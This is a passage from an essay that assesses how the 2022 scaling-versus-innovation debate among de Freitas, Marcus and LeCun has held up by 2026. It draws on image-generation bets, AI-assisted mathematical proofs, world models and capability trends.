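He proposed replacing them with "continual interaction and causal training". A model would keep learning from the results of its actions, and would presumably have to distinguish those actions from evidence about the world, as in the two-box example.

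The 2022 thread does not express this view. In it, he put learning from live experience last on his list, as "on/offline", and wrote only the data item in capitals. The only research he named was an architecture. Four years later, he thought architectures were in decent shape and the training process was the problem. His concern with causation is older than the thread, but I know of nothing from 2022 in which he says the whole recipe should be discarded.

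The proposal is incompatible with scale alone, since more of the same training won't escape a local minimum. It fits scale plus engineering better, though replacing every stage of training is hard to describe as a scaling challenge, and Marcus could reasonably call it a fundamental innovation. It also brings de Freitas closer to Sutton's current view of agents that keep learning in use, but not obviously closer to Marcus on symbols. In the 2021 paper, at least, an ordinary neural network could learn the difference between acting and observing if trained the right way.

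## What did Marcus and LeCun object, and how have their objections fared?

Gary Marcus replied to the thread almost at once, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined in on 17 May 2022. Both expected scaling to fall short of human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about what was missing. Marcus wanted engineers to build in symbol manipulation, while LeCun wanted new ways for neural networks to learn and mentioned explicit symbols only as something others believed in.

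### The red cube and the blue cube

Marcus's central example came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, which could paint an astronaut riding a horse but failed on "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Marcus noted that an earlier model did better on that prompt.

The prompt is hard because "a blue cube on top of a red cube" contains the same words. To tell the two apart, a system has to work out which colour belongs to which cube and which cube is on top. Researchers call this ability to build wholes out of parts compositionality. Surge AI, a company that grades and labels data for AI developers, compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words model", which represents the words present but not their arrangement. Marcus wrote that critics had documented such errors in neural networks since 1988, and that the errors might call for "a fundamental rethink".

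The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of them. In June 2022 he bet $100 against a commenter called Vitor, who thought a real solution would require something close to general intelligence. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would get five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", and ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail.

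| Date | System | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern Branwen, the bet's official judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

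So did Marcus, who hadn't taken part, but he thought it was a bad bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that developers can train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years, so passing five such prompts doesn't show general mastery. He asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that 4o couldn't quite manage a longer prompt involving a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once.

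Memorised prompts can't explain all the improvement, and some of the best evidence for that comes from Marcus. He found that 4o could put a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee in the hands of a scientist at a nightclub, which is the red-cube problem with different objects. Many of the failures he found came from prompts for dogs, bears and bicycles with the wrong number of parts, which contradict nearly every picture the model had learned from. By mid-2025, the particular error he had pointed to was much rarer, but the general ability was still patchy. He predicts that counterexamples will remain easy to find at the end of 2027, which can't be judged for another year.

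The bet is weaker evidence about scaling. Surge AI described Alexander's side as the view that "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models" would fix these errors, but the terms let developers change anything they liked, and the systems in the table differ in more than size.

### Symbols in the machine or in the world

De Freitas had written that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols. Marcus replied that this was wrong about history, because many neural-network enthusiasts had argued against symbols for decades, and wrong about the technology, because the best systems of 2022 couldn't handle a red cube on a blue one. He also pointed out that nearly all the world's software, from web browsers to spreadsheets, still depends on hand-coded knowledge.

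De Freitas instead treated symbols as external tools. A person can do algebra on paper without having been born knowing it, and a network might likewise learn to use notations and programs that exist outside it. He and Marcus therefore disagreed about whether engineers would have to build in the symbolic part, as Marcus expected, or networks would learn it, as de Freitas expected.

The systems of 2026 routinely use symbols, and both men can cite them as support for their views. Marcus's best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, Marcus reported in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that it has a 3,167-line component at its centre that matches patterns by explicit rules, as classical symbolic AI does. Anthropic's engineers had put symbolic machinery around a language model because they needed reliability, though the language model writes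 the user's program.

It is harder to say whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports Marcus or de Freitas. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar environments operate. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, Astra scored 63%, or 99% with different software connecting it to the test, and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. It did this partly by writing itself compact notes about the objects in each environment and what the controls did to them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. De Freitas could feel vindicated too, since a big network was creating and manipulating symbols. To decide between them, you'd need to know whether OpenAI designed that behaviour or the model learned it, and Marcus complained that outsiders knew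 little about how the system works.

The evidence from mathematics is clearer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the models produced 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified the proof.

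It is hard to imagine a stronger demonstration that neural networks can create and manipulate symbols. Lean also fits de Freitas's idea of a tool in the world almost exactly, because people wrote it to check proofs and the models learned to use it. But the proof also shows how much the models depend on such tools. The written version is about 250,000 pages long, and without a symbolic checker nobody would have much reason to trust it. On this evidence, de Freitas was right that networks could learn to use symbols, though Marcus was also right that reliable systems would need them.

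Marcus doesn't think any of this amounts to AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months, which AGI wouldn't have needed. That argument works less well for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released on 6 October, because people steered the model far less. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) said he had thought that release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, until Alpöge's proof made him reconsider.

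Marcus also worried that the system behind the October results might not work outside mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that it might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. This is a better objection than the red cube, because a program can check a proof but not whether a business plan is sound or a patient has understood a diagnosis. Marcus also has a more concrete test, a bet on ten tasks that he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them.

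Marcus still favors combining neural networks with explicit reasoning. He and Belle recommend this in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), which argues against the idea that "scaling is all you need."

### Data, compute and a pair of gloves

In October 2022 Marcus suggested three ways scaling might fail. The first was a shortage of data. He cited a formal proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen that language models of the time would need "an infeasible amount of data" to extract meaning from text, though he warned that the proof rested on too many assumptions to be accepted without question.

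Developers have since worked around part of this problem through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give a model tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs and proofs, and reward it when an automatic check succeeds. The model can then learn from its own attempts as well as from what people have written. This also fits de Freitas's request for "INNOVATIVE DATA". The shortage persists where checking is difficult or recordings are scarce. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that some start-ups now pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do other household chores.

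The second shortage was compute. Marcus cited a manuscript by Miguel Solano, to which he was contributing, on what it would take to scale models up to Big Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The manuscript's estimate was just over a quarter of all the electricity the United States used in 2022, or roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. No laboratory has had close to that much. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the computers in the largest operating site have a capacity of 946 megawatts. Running them at full power for a year would use about 8 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the estimate. Models have still improved greatly.

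Marcus now worries more about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a reported $10 billion cost of developing Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and a 29% fall in Nvidia's value over six months, though he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. If investors lose patience, scaling will slow, which would be a serious problem for the laboratories but wouldn't show that scaling had stopped working.

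Third, Marcus suggested that some important abilities might not improve with size. Laura Ruis and colleagues had tested whether models understand implicature, meaning what a speaker conveys without saying it. If you ask "Did you leave fingerprints?" and someone answers "I wore gloves", they mean no. The best model scored 80.6%, and according to Marcus, size made almost no difference for most models. He wrote that a plateau at 80% on even one task this important "might spell game over for scaling".

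But the study had found only the best score of 2022, which doesn't establish a plateau. Marcus also gave no human score, so his readers couldn't tell how far the models were behind people. The flat trend across sizes was stronger evidence, because it suggested that making those particular models bigger wouldn't help, though training them differently still might. In November 2026 Marcus still thought that AI systems "remain poor at following instructions", a related complaint, but he gave no measurements to support it.

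### LeCun's missing concepts

In his post, which Choe (2022) reproduces in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, LeCun called scaling "necessary but not sufficient" because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He also wanted them to predict the effects of their actions and to plan by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. He said all this should be compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way of training neural networks by small adjustments. He also rejected the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised.

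Gato illustrates what he thought was missing, because its training never required it to predict what an action would do.

LeCun calls the missing part a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a good world model can compare sequences of actions before taking them and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal, even in a situation it has never met. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why LeCun doesn't expect token prediction to produce such a model. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because there are only so many words, but video has far more possibilities. A single patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels, the size Gato used, can take about 10^1,850 different values, and most of the detail is unpredictable anyway.

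His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what will happen. An encoder f turns each observation into an abstract summary, and a predictor g estimates the next summary from the present one and an action. In simplified form, training tries to reduce

‖g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the action. The encoder can drop whatever nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The difficulty is that it can also drop everything. If f gives the same output for all observations, g can predict that output perfectly, and the error falls to zero without the system having learned anything. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is a central problem in his approach.

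He has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such systems. Transformer reports one encouraging result from his time at Meta, in which a robot using a model called V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. But the field is young. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

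LeCun's case is strongest for tasks in the physical world, such as driving. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet according to Transformer it still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason. People evidently have some way of learning from much less experience, and nobody has reproduced that ability by giving a system more experience.

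LeCun's case against language models has held up less well. In the 2026 interview he said that developers must train them for every situation they may encounter, and that outside those situations they produce nonsense. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with this claim, because it built a usable model of each environment even though all of them were new to it. The environments are much simpler than a kitchen, so the results don't settle the question. LeCun also said that pure language models don't search for answers, but conceded that some newer systems generate many candidates and select the best, which he called "a very primitive form" of search.

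He still believes that the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Nothing short of human-level AI seems likely to prove him wrong, because he said in 2022 that nobody knew how many concepts were missing. De Freitas's open-ended list is similarly hard to disprove, so both men could cite the same new training method as support.

Some of de Freitas's colleagues also had doubts. Murray Shanahan saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would bring human-level generalisation. He had also published examples of Flamingo, DeepMind's model for answering questions about images, misunderstanding a picture, and Flamingo's lead author, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, added more examples. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recently said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", but gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

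### What drove the progress after 2022

The critics underestimated how far models would get, whatever the cause. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

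Compute grew quickly over the same period. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Time horizons have therefore doubled more than twice as fast as the computing power of chips sold. On long tasks, however, a modest improvement in accuracy can lengthen the time horizon dramatically, so this difference doesn't prove that something besides compute was responsible.

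Training methods were changing too. *Transformer* credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. This method uses a great deal of compute, so Sutton would recognise it as a general method that scales, but it differs from the next-token prediction that produced GPT-3. The record since 2022 is therefore weak evidence for scale alone. A proper test would mean training a 2022 design by 2022 methods with 2026 compute and comparing it with current models, which no laboratory has an obvious reason to pay for.

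What happened instead resembles a prediction Kevlin Henney made in his O'Reilly essay of August 2022. He argued that scaling up an existing approach works up to a point, after which further growth needs a different one. He compared this to a small business, which can't grow into Amazon by using bigger spreadsheets. The transformer remained in use, though, so the change was less drastic than his comparison suggests.

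Smaller experiments can separate the effects of design from those of size. For example, the full-bandwidth transformer is a 2026 design that feeds a model's internal results back into it. One-billion-parameter versions matched or almost matched standard transformers trained on roughly one and a half times as much text, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Better design can therefore substitute for some scale, which is one reason we can't tell from the overall record how much each contributed.

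John Langford, a co-author of that work, left Microsoft in the autumn of 2026 over how to divide effort between the two. He had helped found AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people that Microsoft moved from its research division into Microsoft AI that September. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) describes Microsoft AI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He grants that bigger models predict better and that scaling gives a business more predictable returns than research. But he thinks giving up research altogether is short-sighted, because a design that halves the cost of training and running models would be worth a great deal of money to an industry with investments approaching a trillion dollars.

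Langford's account is one side of a workplace dispute. Microsoft's page for AI Frontiers says the group will continue its research on agents and models inside Microsoft AI. De Freitas works at Microsoft AI, but Langford doesn't mention him. Langford attributes the policy to leaders who came from the start-up Inflection. De Freitas, however, came from DeepMind and had proposed in June that the field replace its whole training process.
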